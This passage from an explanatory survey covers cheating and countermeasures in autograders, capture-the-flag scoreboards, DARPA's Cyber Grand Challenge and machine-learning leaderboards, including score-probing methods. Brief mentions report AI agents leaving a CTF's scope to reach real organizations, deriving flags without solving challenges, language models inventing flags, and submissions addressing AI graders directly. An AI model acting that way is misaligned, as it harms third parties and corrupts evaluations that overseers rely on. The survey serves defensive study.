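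The Stanford student rejected compatibility as a reason to offer no protection, and built Securescope, a replacement for Gradescope's standard container. The instructor's grading code keeps its administrator rights, while the submitted program runs under a separate account that cannot change the files controlling the grading. Securescope also blocks network connections. The grading code adds a one-time secret value to the result only after the submitted program has run, so a program that crashes the grader can't leave a valid forged score behind. These protections are all off by default, so old grading code runs unchanged until its author adapts it.

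Adapting the grader of a Stanford cryptography course to use Securescope took about 20 minutes. The official solution and several students' submissions got the same results as before, and the attacks tried against the adapted grader failed. The test was small, and the developer did not claim that Securescope stops every attack. Many graders load the student's code into their own process, where a second user account helps little. The developer wrote that real security requires separate processes with separate privileges.

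Gradescope's *Code Autograder Best Practices* also recommends that instructors run student code in its own process under a restricted account, with a small untrusted program passing back the values the code returns. The grader should decide whether those values are correct, because a student who took over the small program could otherwise make it report a pass. The advice is sound, but the grading code still starts with full rights, and each instructor has to build the separation.

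### What each defense costs

Technical separation protects best against programs that read or change what they shouldn't. *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015) describes a course that already ran submissions under their own account. The main drawback is the staff time required. TU Dortmund's *Improved security in the C/C++ Autograder* explains that when one grader for C and C++ began running tests under a restricted account, instructors had reason to rewrite tests that relied on files opened earlier. Some assignments also need access that a sandbox removes. Kaashoek left the internet open in a grader for MIT's security course because students' programs had to download files from unpredictable addresses. *DOMtutor* (2026) suggests that courses can save some staff time by adopting a contest judge, whose developers have already dealt with the details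 of sandboxing.

Separating student code from the tests does not stop a program that simply prints the expected answers. Hidden or randomized tests address this, but they make grading less transparent. Kratzke objects to hiding tests because students should always know why they lost points. Gradescope suggests hiding some tests until later as a compromise. It also warns that a faulty program can pass random tests on one run and fail them on the next, and advises using a fixed random seed so that instructors can repeat the run. Hidden tests also need protection from being read. *Security Analysis of CAT-SOOP* (Boominathan, Erabelli and colleagues, 2018) describes reading hidden tests through error messages in CAT-SOOP, a grading system that many MIT courses used, even though its sandbox kept students from altering the tests.

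Human readers can catch tricks that no test covers if they read the right version. In its 2020 reply, Gradescope pointed out that it stores every submission and students can't edit one afterwards, so an instructor could find the malicious code. A Stanford course on language processing had 647 students and 26 teaching assistants in 2023, or a manageable 25 or so final submissions per assistant for each assignment. But a student could steal the tests with an early draft and then hide it by submitting a series of honest ones, and each assistant might have to read hundreds of programs to check every draft. If an AI model reads the submissions instead, students can include text that addresses the model directly. The system in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) filters submissions for this reason, and staff still review every score before release.

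The other half of Gradescope's response was academic penalties. These are easy to announce and probably deter many students who could lose their degree. But they don't help when nobody notices an attack, and they seem too harsh for some tricks. Kratzke describes overfitting and evasion as a last resort of novices who can't solve the problem. Taking away these students' points seems fairer than opening a disciplinary case, while a student who forges a grade has clearly done something worse.

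Some teachers invite the attacks instead. One professor offered extra credit to anyone who could extract the hidden tests, and closed each hole that a student found. After some years nobody in the class managed it, as a former student recalls in *fun with side channels* (2018). Northeastern University's *Project 8* (2024), a bonus project, asked students to attack a course autograder that gave every submission a zero. Gast and colleagues recommend such invitations too, partly because they teach students how to report a flaw responsibly. Staff need time to fix the flaws that students find.

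## Capture-the-flag contests: when hackers attack the scoreboard

Most students who trick an autograder are beginners, but CTF players practice breaking into computers and see the scoreboard as another target. The scoreboard has to be able to check every flag, so a team that breaks into it may not need to solve any challenges.

CTFs have two main formats. In a jeopardy-style contest, teams pick challenges from a board and submit a flag for each one they solve, without interacting with other teams. In an attack-defense contest, every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable programs, called services, and has to repair its own copy while stealing flags from everyone else's. Attack-defense contests are much harder to run. *Ten Years of iCTF* (Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, 2014) counted only 8 among the top 50 competitions on CTFTime, a site that lists and ranks CTFs.

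### From part of the game to out of scope

In earlier years, many players and organizers considered attacking the contest's own machines to be within the spirit of a CTF. A team that got into the scoreboard could raise its score or mark extra challenges as solved. The organizers would take the points away, and some would award a bonus for finding the flaw.

Other tricks needed less skill. Players found challenges before their release, searched shared machines for tools earlier teams had left behind, or stole a flag and removed it so that no other team could find it. When a flag was hidden on a made-up person's social-media profile, some teams copied the flag and reported the profile as fake until the site took it down. Players usually tell these stories without naming the contest, so it's hard to know how common the tricks were.

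By 2016 players openly disagreed about which attacks were acceptable. At the finals of CODEGATE, a contest in Seoul with $55,000 in prizes, the team LC↯BC took full control of every game server and also got into the scoreboard server. The organizers had left a publicly known flaw unpatched and given every machine the same administrator password, so once a team had broken into one machine, separating them gave no protection. According to LC↯BC's *CODEGATEgate* (2016), the team could have scored every flag but submitted only those it had earned.

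The organizers disqualified LC↯BC for a different reason. Two of its six players had played over the internet, and one of them had solved the challenge that put the team in first place ten minutes before the end. The rules shown during the game didn't mention remote help, although another page on CODEGATE's website limited teams in the finals to four players. After the contest, the organizers polled the teams, which voted 7 to 3 that remote help was bad, and then announced the disqualification.

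LC↯BC argued that whatever the rules don't mention is allowed. Several players replied in comments on its post that everyone knows remote help is cheating at an on-site final, and one wanted the team disqualified for taking over the servers without reporting it. The post gives only LC↯BC's side. In it, the team denies attacking the operating server but confirms compromising the contest's infrastructure, and those answers are hard to reconcile.

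Organizers now usually write down which machines and methods are in scope, as picoCTF does. The student group Crimson Defense also forbids multiple accounts and brute-force guessing. The ban on guessing is partly meant to prevent accidents, because newcomers who run automated tools can overload a server. A written scope makes penalties easier to justify, but it doesn't stop anyone from going outside it. AI agents have since left the scope of a CTF and reached real organizations.

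### How scoreboards failed

The student team hxp lost control of the scoreboard at the first CTF it organized. In hxp's *Organizing our first CTF*, one of the organizers congratulates the team responsible, More Smoked Leet Chicken, and takes the blame for leaving out a database constraint or a lock.

Those two remedies suggest a gap between checking and acting, like the one in the tracing sandboxes of programming contests. A scoreboard checks that a team hasn't already solved a challenge and then adds the points. If two submissions arrive almost together, both may pass the check before the scoreboard records either, and the team gets its points twice. A database constraint prevents a second entry for the same team and challenge, and a lock makes the scoreboard process submissions one at a time.

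The organizers of OpenCTF, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2018, invited players to attack the scoreboard. They published its source code and offered points for a new flaw. Companies run similar schemes, called bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In *Scoreboard Bug Bounty* (2018), Neg9, a participating team, describes what it found.

Players were supposed to submit flags through one program, which logged what they did. A second, internal service then recorded the points. The organizers assumed that only their own program would contact this service, so it had no identity checks and kept no log of connections. However, a server setting let players reach it. The organizers had also released a database with a hash of each flag (a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original). Publishing hashes is often safe, but the internal service accepted the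 hash itself as proof of a solution.

Together, these mistakes would have let a team award itself every challenge without leaving a trace. Neg9 tried this on the bounty challenge and received 1,337 points. The organizers quickly blocked the method before the team could score anything else. The bounty exposed a serious flaw while affecting only one challenge, but running it on the live scoreboard was a risk the organizers could have avoided by using a copy a week earlier.

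Many organizers use CTFd, an open-source contest platform, instead of writing their own scoreboard. This spares them mistakes like hxp's, but every contest that uses the platform shares its flaws. NVD's *CVE-2020-7245 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let an attacker take over any account whose username she knew, if the contest had email enabled. CTFd's developers had assumed that usernames were unique, but the registration check in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.2 did not guarantee this, so a password reset could change the wrong person's password. An administrator's account would have been the most valuable target, since administrators manage the challenges and their flags.

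CTFd (2020) released a fix on January 21, 2020. It also advised organizers to replace their installation's secret key and reset every administrator's password, because an update doesn't remove an attacker who already has access. The new version emails users when someone resets their password, so they are more likely to notice a takeover.

Later versions of CTFd had other flaws. One let an attacker extract flags if an administrator opened a malicious web page. CTFd fixed it by no longer returning a distinctive error for an empty page of search results, because that error gave information away. NVD's *CVE-2024-11716 Detail* records another flaw that let players switch brackets (contest divisions) after the contest had started, although the developers meant them to choose only once, at registration.

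### Flags that players share, guess or destroy

Even if nobody breaks into the scoreboard, teams can cheat by trading flags. When a challenge has the same flag for every team, a traded flag is identical to an earned one.

Per-team flags let the organizer detect when teams trade flags. The organizer gives each team a copy of the challenge with a different flag and records which flag belongs to which team. If Team B submits Team A's flag, the organizer knows that Team B didn't get it from its own copy and can identify both teams involved.

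Team A may still be innocent, since Team B could have stolen the flag or found it in a public chat. Separate copies also require more computing power, and a challenge that consists of a downloadable file needs a new version for every team. The biggest weakness is that teams can share the solution instead of the flag, and each team can then use it to extract its own flag. Per-team flags therefore mainly catch careless cheats. They also do little to help if players can work out a flag without solving the challenge, as AI agents could in the ExploitGym evaluation.

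Organizers sometimes plant a flag to see who will use it. The administrators of TAMUctf used a fake account to give one to a member of the student team InfoSecIITR, and another member submitted it. The team removed both students and said it had warned them against submitting the flag. A planted flag identifies someone willing to break the rules when offered help, but it doesn't show where that person's other flags came from.

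The Brigham Young University students who ran BYUCTF 2026 had to ban 65 teams to get a top ten they considered clean. One organizer recalls in *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026) expecting to ban five to seven of the top 25. Instead, they banned all of the first 21 and published no ranking for days.

BYUCTF had banned the use of AI to solve challenges. Apart from violations of that ban, the most common cheating the organizers detected was registering a second team to get around submission limits. This happened in open-source intelligence challenges, where players search public material for facts. The organizers limit attempts in these challenges because the answer may be a place name or a date, which is easier to guess than a long random string. A second team gets a fresh set of attempts and can pass on any correct answers. This is score probing combined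 with forbidden help between two accounts that probably belong to the same people.

In the vast majority of the 65 bans, the organizers banned a whole team because of one member, which is partly why they withheld the list of names. They also often found AI use hard to prove, so some bans may have been mistaken. They had disqualified very few teams in 2025, but the organizer admits that they may not have been looking.

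Wrong answers can help with such investigations. hxp logged every submission, and the log showed that one player had clearly worked on the challenge, because they pasted an entire script into the flag box twelve seconds before submitting the correct flag. Organizers who ban AI now search their logs for invented flags, because a language model that can't solve a challenge sometimes makes up a plausible flag, which its user may submit without checking.

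In attack-defense contests, teams can also destroy flags. At rwthCTF 2013, which had about 65 active teams, several deleted or overwrote flags after stealing them. The organizers had prepared for this by awarding a point for a stolen flag only if their server could still retrieve it from the victim's service later, so a team that destroyed the flag lost its own point too. But the published FAQ left out this rule, and the submission server reported a score even though the point might not count. Some teams noticed the missing points and stopped, while others continued and lost more. According to oldeurope's *Scoring in rwthCTF 2013* (2013), the organizers considered recalculating the scores but decided against it because any change would have been unfair to somebody.

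### Scores that others can check

The University of California, Santa Barbara has run iCTF, an attack-defense contest for students, since 2003. It grew from 7 teams in the first year to 123 in 2013. Vigna and colleagues keep the state of the game in a central database, which players can't access directly and the contest's other components use through a narrow interface. One year the organizers let every component access the database directly, and changes to its structure broke other people's code.

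They advise recording each change to a team's score as a new row in a table, with the reason for the change and the component that made it, instead of storing the score as a single number that the software overwrites. Nothing edits the old rows, so if a bug gives a team 500 extra points, the organizers can find the row responsible and recompute the total. They also log every action in the game, a record that OpenCTF's internal service lacked.

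The organizers also have to prevent teams from protecting their flags without repairing their services. A program called a scorebot regularly places a new flag in each service and retrieves it with a password that only the organizers know. It also adds dummy flags, and because the defenders don't know which flag is active, they have to protect them all. The organizers disguise the scorebot's visits as traffic from other teams so that a team can't make its service available only to the scorebot. Each service runs under its own user account by default, so a break-in at one doesn't expose the others' flags.

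Separating the machines offers further protection. hxp kept its scoreboard on a different server from the challenges, and players could reach the six challenge machines only through a seventh that forwarded their connections. A player who escaped from a challenge was therefore still not on the server that held the scores.

Good records also help when the organizers make a mistake. In its first year organizing DEF CON CTF, one of the longest-running and most prestigious contests, the Order of the Overflow calculated the defense points incorrectly for two days. According to the group's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, a competing team noticed the error, and the organizers showed all the team captains the faulty code and the corrected scores. For its 2019 contest, Order of the Overflow (2019) published a database of about 1.7 gigabytes with all the game's events and invited anyone to recalculate the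 results. Players could already see most of this data, with a delay, during the first two days of the contest.

Organizers can recalculate scores to correct a wrong formula, but they can't rerun a contest in which teams would have acted differently. Both rwthCTF and the Order of the Overflow had this problem. In 2018 one team broke into a service for about 45 minutes but got only flags full of zeroes, because the organizers' system had failed. The organizers repaired the system but couldn't award flags that had never existed.

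The organizers then built a checker for out-of-date flags. In 2020 it wasn't running for every service, although they believed it was, and one service went for hours without valid new flags. Two leading teams reported the problem, but the organizers at first thought it was a feature of that service. They concluded that they needed a separate, repeatedly tested component that only checks flags.

The 2020 contest also showed the danger of enforcing rules too quickly. One challenge forbade teams to obfuscate their repaired programs, or make them deliberately hard to read. After a rival complained, the organizers glanced at a program from the team Tea Deliverers, agreed that it was obfuscated, and cut the team off for about six minutes. The program was only compressed, which the organizers considered acceptable, and they apologized for not asking the team first.

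### DARPA's contest for programs

In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA held an attack-defense contest in which every player was a program. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4. Each finalist brought a "cyber reasoning system" that had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair its own copy, and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable.

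The organizers had good reason to expect cheating, because the programs' creators were among the best hackers in the world and almost $7 million of government money was at stake. Thompson and Vidas (2018) describe in *CGC Monitor* how they and their colleagues tried to prevent it.

They began by restricting the environment. The contest software ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA's team had built for the purpose, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. It offered programs only seven system calls, where an ordinary operating system has hundreds, so a submission had much less to misuse. The organizers also fixed the kernel version months in advance, so that nobody could influence the contest by slipping a change into a later version. This made security updates harder, and CODEGATE had just shown the danger of an old kernel, but at DARPA's final no player could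 attack a server directly.

The competing systems were never connected to one another. Each uploaded its repairs and attacks to the organizers' machines, which ran them. A system could launch at most ten attacks per round on each service of each rival, so it couldn't win by flooding rivals with traffic.

The seven systems stood on a raised stage, with a physical gap between them and the outside world. A robot carried discs of game data across the gap, but only outward. Once the game began, the teams had to stand back and couldn't even restart a service. Referees had to leave their phones outside. The organizers insisted on keeping all the cabling visible to show that there were no hidden inputs, though an electrician quoted in DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style* thought this looked ugly.

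The organizers also inspected the submissions, using a separate set of 32 servers to simulate the entire contest system. They ran the competitors' software in the simulation and watched for signs of an attack on the operating system, such as an attempt to gain higher privileges. They found nobody trying to subvert the contest. The monitoring could find only what its designers had thought to look for, but a submission would have had trouble interfering with it because none of the monitoring code ran on the simulated machines.

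To make the results checkable, the organizers wanted a repeated round with the same inputs to give the same scores. They replaced true randomness with a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Anyone who chose the seed alone could have predicted the game, so the organizers mixed contributions from DARPA and all the teams to create the seeds and committed to them in advance.

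Time was harder to control. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) reports that small variations in elapsed time made a large difference for services that finished quickly. The organizers got repeatable measurements only after moving all their components to a different operating system and tuning it carefully. They advise other organizers not to score elapsed time.

### What the scoring formula rewarded

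DARPA's organizers multiplied three numbers to score each service:

Score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair broke functions or slowed the program down. The security score rewarded resisting attacks, and the evaluation score rewarded proving flaws. The contest multiplied the three scores, so a team couldn't win by shutting down its service to make it perfectly safe.

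The qualifying round was online, and the organizers worried that one team might register many fake ones. The fake teams could submit attacks that the real team already knew how to stop, which would raise its security score without making its software safer. Price and colleagues therefore gave a repair a security score of zero unless it stopped at least one of the organizers' own attacks. In the final, rivals supplied all the attacks. A team's security score was 2 if they all failed and 1 if any succeeded, while its evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of rivals it successfully attacked. The table compares the scores for four strategies, assuming perfect availability and, in the final, a single rival that does nothing.

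| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

Doing nothing was a decent strategy in the final. A team that replaced a service scored zero for it during the next round, while rivals examined the new version. Only 20 of the 82 sets of programs were successfully attacked, so several teams lost points by repairing services that nobody broke into. Price and colleagues think that keeping their own attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend themselves.

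The teams also found loopholes. One team's attacks kept a rival's processor busy after they had scored, which could slow the rival's other services and lower its availability. The organizers had limited the number of attacks to prevent this sort of harm, but they did not limit what a successful attack could do afterwards. They called it a clever hack and did not measure whether it affected the scores.

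Another loophole came from an attempt to make the scoring fairer. Many of the contest's programs were so small that even a modest repair would have added a lot of overhead relative to the original, so the organizers padded them with useless data and calculations. Teams learned to remove the padding and could then use the freed resources for general-purpose protection. The availability score was supposed to discourage such protection and encourage teams to repair the actual flaw.

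An attack did not have to use the flaw that a program's author had planted. Thompson and Vidas traced the 20 successful attacks and found that six used flaws unknown to the author and four used the planted flaw in an unexpected way. CAISI counted an unintended route to a crash as cheating in its tests, but in this contest it was legitimate, because DARPA wanted systems that could find any real flaw, and every accepted attack had to demonstrate control over the program or extract secret data from it.

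DARPA (2016) released partial audited results the morning after the final and named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the top-scoring system. The organizers later regretted not telling teams exactly how they measured performance. They had withheld this partly to prevent gaming, and had let teams test their repairs in practice rounds instead. Some teams drew the wrong conclusions and built their systems around them, while others still found the padding.

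## Data-science leaderboards: learning the answers from the scores

Data-science leaderboards are open to score probing because the organizer computes every public score from the hidden labels. Suppose a contest asks which of 1,000 photos show a cat, and a contestant learns that 700 of her answers are right. If she changes one answer and resubmits, the count becomes 701 or 699, and either way she knows that photo's label. She needs only the score, whereas in Mareš's example from programming contests, a program had to read the secret test data before it could leak anything through its run time.

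Many contestants do something similar without meaning to. They try dozens of small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the public score. Some of these changes help in general, but others happen to suit only the examples behind the leaderboard. The model then looks better than it is, which statisticians call overfitting. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) traces the problem to the standard theory of testing, which assumes that models don't depend on the test data. If contestants fixed 400 models in advance and the organizer scored them on 4,000 labels, the theory would guarantee with 95% probability that every measured error rate was within about 0.035 of its true value. That guarantee no longer applies once contestants change their models in response to a score.

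### Climbing without a model

Blum and Hardt showed how far a contestant could climb the public leaderboard by guessing at random. About half of random submissions do slightly better than a coin toss on the public labels by luck, and a contestant who combines many of them adds up these small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the public leaderboard, the public score kept improving with more submissions. The combined guess was still no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000 labels. The contestant didn't need to know which labels were public.

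Hardt also tried the idea on a model of the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool. A contestant who never looked at the contest's data would have climbed from around rank 150 to around rank 6 on the public leaderboard with about 700 submissions. That number is plausible, since one real team made 671. However, Hardt had to make assumptions about the hidden labels, and the public ranking didn't determine who won the money.

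*Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) shows that a single score can sometimes reveal every answer in a small test set. AUC, a common measure for yes-or-no predictions, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher guess than a randomly chosen negative one. In one illustration, four examples have 16 possible labelings. For a certain set of guesses, only one of those labelings gives an AUC of 0.75, so that score reveals all four answers. A perfect score would reveal less, because three labelings fit it.

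Larger test sets are much safer. With 100 test cases, for example, a contestant who already had an AUC of 0.985 and knew how many cases were positive could be certain of 24 labels, a modest gain for someone whose predictions were already so accurate. Whitehill also simulated a method that needs no such head start, but only on 16 test cases. The method has to consider every labeling that fits the score, and Whitehill proved that the number of such labelings grows exponentially with the size of the test set.

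Contests that report log-loss reveal much more about the correct answers. Log-loss penalizes a contestant according to the probability she gave to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. Since each example contributes separately, she can choose her probabilities so that the score reveals several labels at once. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2018) describes using this method in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which had 512 test images in three categories and a limit of five submissions a day. Whitehill recovered every label and got a perfect loss of 0.00000 in fewer than 100 submissions, without downloading the training data or training a model. The result ranked 4th out of 848 because other contestants had reached a perfect score earlier, either legitimately or by cheating.

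Kaggle had meant the first stage mostly as information for contestants. It based the final ranking and the $100,000 in prize money on a larger test set, and Whitehill dropped to 225th. But the 512 images whose labels he knew made up about a quarter of that set, so even without a model he finished ahead of more than 600 other contestants, some of whom may not have tried very hard. Whitehill concluded that organizers should rank contestants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score.

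### Private leaderboards, limits and rounding

A private leaderboard follows this advice if the organizer keeps the two parts of the test set separate. It protects the final ranking, because contestants have no private scores to adapt to, but public scores remain inflated. The public ranking may matter too, since Whitehill points out that even a temporary high rank could make a potential employer look at a contestant's résumé. A private test set also works only once, because contestants can adapt to the published private scores in any later contest that uses the same data.

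Submission limits slow probing. Kaggle's limit of five a day didn't stop Whitehill because the contest lasted long enough. A contestant can also get around a limit by opening more accounts.

Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt show that random guessing still works when the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. For 4,000 labels that is about 0.016, while Kaggle rounded to 0.00001. An organizer who rounded to the nearest 0.02 would hide most of the differences that contestants care about. Whitehill reports that first and second place in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, were 0.0003 apart in AUC.

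### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that gives a contestant a new score only when she has clearly improved. They measure each submission by its loss, where lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, the loss can be the share of wrong answers. The organizer chooses a step size, η (eta), and handles each submission as follows.

1. Compute the loss on the hidden labels.
2. If it is more than η below the loss currently on display for this contestant, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
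3. Otherwise, display the old value again.

In symbols:

R<sub>t</sub> = [R<sub>S</sub>(f<sub>t</sub>)]<sub>η</sub> if R<sub>S</sub>(f<sub>t</sub>) < R<sub>t−1</sub> − η, and R<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t−1</sub> otherwise

Here f<sub>t</sub> is the contestant's t-th submission, S is the set of hidden examples used for the leaderboard, R<sub>S</sub>(f<sub>t</sub>) is the submission's loss on S, and R<sub>t</sub> is the value displayed after that submission. The square brackets with η mean rounding to the nearest multiple of η. The starting value R<sub>0</sub> is infinite, so the first submission always gets a score.

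The loss lies between 0 and 1, so with a step size of η the displayed value can fall only about 1/η times, or 50 times for a step of 0.02. A contestant who makes 10,000 submissions mostly sees the same number again. Everything she saw on the leaderboard can be reconstructed from when the value fell and what it fell to, so there are comparatively few possible histories. Blum and Hardt's proof applies the standard theory to all of them at once.

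They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed value and the true loss of the contestant's best submission so far. The true loss is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. For any strategy a contestant might use, the probability that the value on display after t submissions is off by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · log(4t/η) + 1)

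where n is the number of examples in S, ε (epsilon) is any positive number, and log is the natural logarithm. A small step lets through more information and a large one makes the display coarse. With a well-chosen step, the theorem gives, with high probability,

leaderboard error ≤ C · (log(kn) / n)<sup>1/3</sup>

where k is the total number of submissions and C is a constant that depends on neither k nor n. On a leaderboard that reports every score exactly, random guessing can push the error up in proportion to √(k/n). The number of submissions enters the Ladder's bound only through its logarithm, so a contestant gains very little by submitting more. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n). They left open whether a better method could close the gap between the two bounds.

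Suppose a contestant guesses at random on 4,000 public yes-or-no labels. Her true error rate is always 0.50, but the measured rate of a single submission typically differs from that by about 0.008. On an exact leaderboard, she can tell which submissions were lucky and combine them. On a Ladder with a step of 0.02, if her first submission shows 0.50, the leaderboard will show an improvement only when a later one scores below 0.48, which about one random submission in 175 does. The next improvement must be below 0.46, which about one in five million achieves. The table gives approximate results for both leaderboards.

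| Random submissions | Error rate on an exact leaderboard | Error rate on the Ladder | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The Ladder column applies only to this way of guessing. The theorem's guarantee against arbitrary strategies is much weaker. With 4,000 labels and a step of 0.07, it keeps the displayed score within about 0.21 of the true score after 400 submissions, with 95% probability. That is too loose to be much use in a contest of this size. But the bound rises only to about 0.24 after 40,000 submissions, when the exact leaderboard is wrong by 0.46.

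Organizers may find it hard to choose a step in advance, so Blum and Hardt also describe a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. It uses a statistical test to check whether a new submission beats the previous best, and the required improvement shrinks as submissions get better. They ran this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. Since that contest had shown little overfitting, the experiment mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

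The Ladder doesn't confirm small but real improvements by honest contestants. The basic version also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that tracks the score at each rank instead of each contestant's best, so extra accounts don't help. Three years after they published the Ladder, Whitehill didn't know of any contest that used it.

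### The reusable holdout

Scientists face the same problem when they keep testing new ideas on one dataset. The usual precaution is to set some data aside as a holdout and check the final result on it once. If the check fails and they revise the idea, they need a new holdout. *The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, presents a way to use the same holdout many times, based on methods for protecting privacy in data analysis.

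The scientist explores the training data freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm. If a result is about the same on both datasets, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If the results differ noticeably, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (Feldman, 2015) describes the two principles as revealing no information about the holdout and adding a small amount of noise. The noise makes it hard to learn anything about a single example, much as it would protect one patient in a medical database.

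The reusable holdout's protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries that a dataset of n examples can support grows in proportion to n if scientists simply reuse the data, and to n² with the reusable holdout. Ignoring constant factors, 4,000 examples would support about 4,000 queries in the first case and 16 million in the second. The Ladder avoids this limit because it estimates only the quality of the best submission so far, not of every submission. It also fits contests better, since contestants often submit only predictions for the test data, which leaves the organizer without a training result to compare them with.

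### Baidu's extra accounts

The best-known case of a team exceeding a submission limit comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge that companies used to compare their systems. Its test server allowed two submissions a week. On May 19, 2015, the organizers announced that one group had used several accounts to get around the limit, and on June 2 they identified the group as a team from the Chinese search company Baidu.

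ImageNet (2015) reported that the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014, and May 13, 2015. One account would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time. During five days in March, the team submitted more than 40 times.

The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. With a lead that small, a few lucky submissions might matter. The organizers explained that a team with so many attempts could pick the best of many nearly identical systems and gain "a small but potentially significant advantage", and that it could also use the test results to choose its research direction. They did not estimate how much Baidu had gained, and said that to stay neutral they could not interpret or review any team's results.

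They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit to the server or the challenge for 12 months. The ban covered all the challenge's tasks because the tasks shared some data, so anything Baidu had learned from one could help with another. The team apologized for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu reportedly fired the team's leader, Ren Wu, who denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless", according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015).

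### What happened across 120 Kaggle contests

Random guessing and Whitehill's probing show what a determined contestant can do. Roelofs and colleagues studied how much overfitting happens when thousands of people are simply trying to win. They compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. A public score well above the private one would suggest overfitting.

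They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. First they plotted the public and private accuracy of every submission. If contestants were only fitting the public part, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy leveled off. In all but one contest, the two rose together. The exception was a contest on robots detecting surfaces, whose organizers confirmed that they hadn't split the data purely at random.

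Next they looked at the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public leaderboard. Some contests now showed a gap, but usually a small one. In an insurance contest with more than 24,000 submissions, for example, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Finally, they calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce gaps as large as the real ones. Many contests had more large gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. But with a test set of nearly 200,000 examples, this method can detect differences too small to matter.

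Five of the 34 contests had much larger gaps on average. Roelofs and colleagues attribute most of these gaps to very small test sets or uneven splits. One contest's test data came from the brain recordings of only seven people. The researchers had too little data to calculate the same statistics for the contests that used other measures, but the plots looked similar. They tentatively suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting.

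This is good evidence that ordinary contestants rarely do much damage, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt had suggested a possible reason. If people use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are effectively running the Ladder themselves. Some of the protection would then come from contestants' habits, and organizers can't count on those when somebody attacks the scores. The comparison would also miss contestants who obtained the hidden labels directly, because their public and private scores would rise together.

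Software that tests many settings automatically might overfit more than people do. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined such searches and found no harm from overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of runs. In the other 40% or so, the search ended with a worse setting than one it had already tried.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also benefit from repeated scores by publishing only the best one. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI chatbots, relies on visitors' votes instead of a fixed set of hidden answers. A visitor types in a question, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into a score for each chatbot, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

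*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to publish. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

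Publishing only the best of several scores raises the result even if the models are equally good, because each score includes some luck. In one test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company that ran the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the two identical copies' scores were not meaningfully different because their margins of error overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from such random differences.

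The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies were around 20 points. A rough calculation from these suggests that the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average, which is enough to pass several rivals but far less than 100 points.

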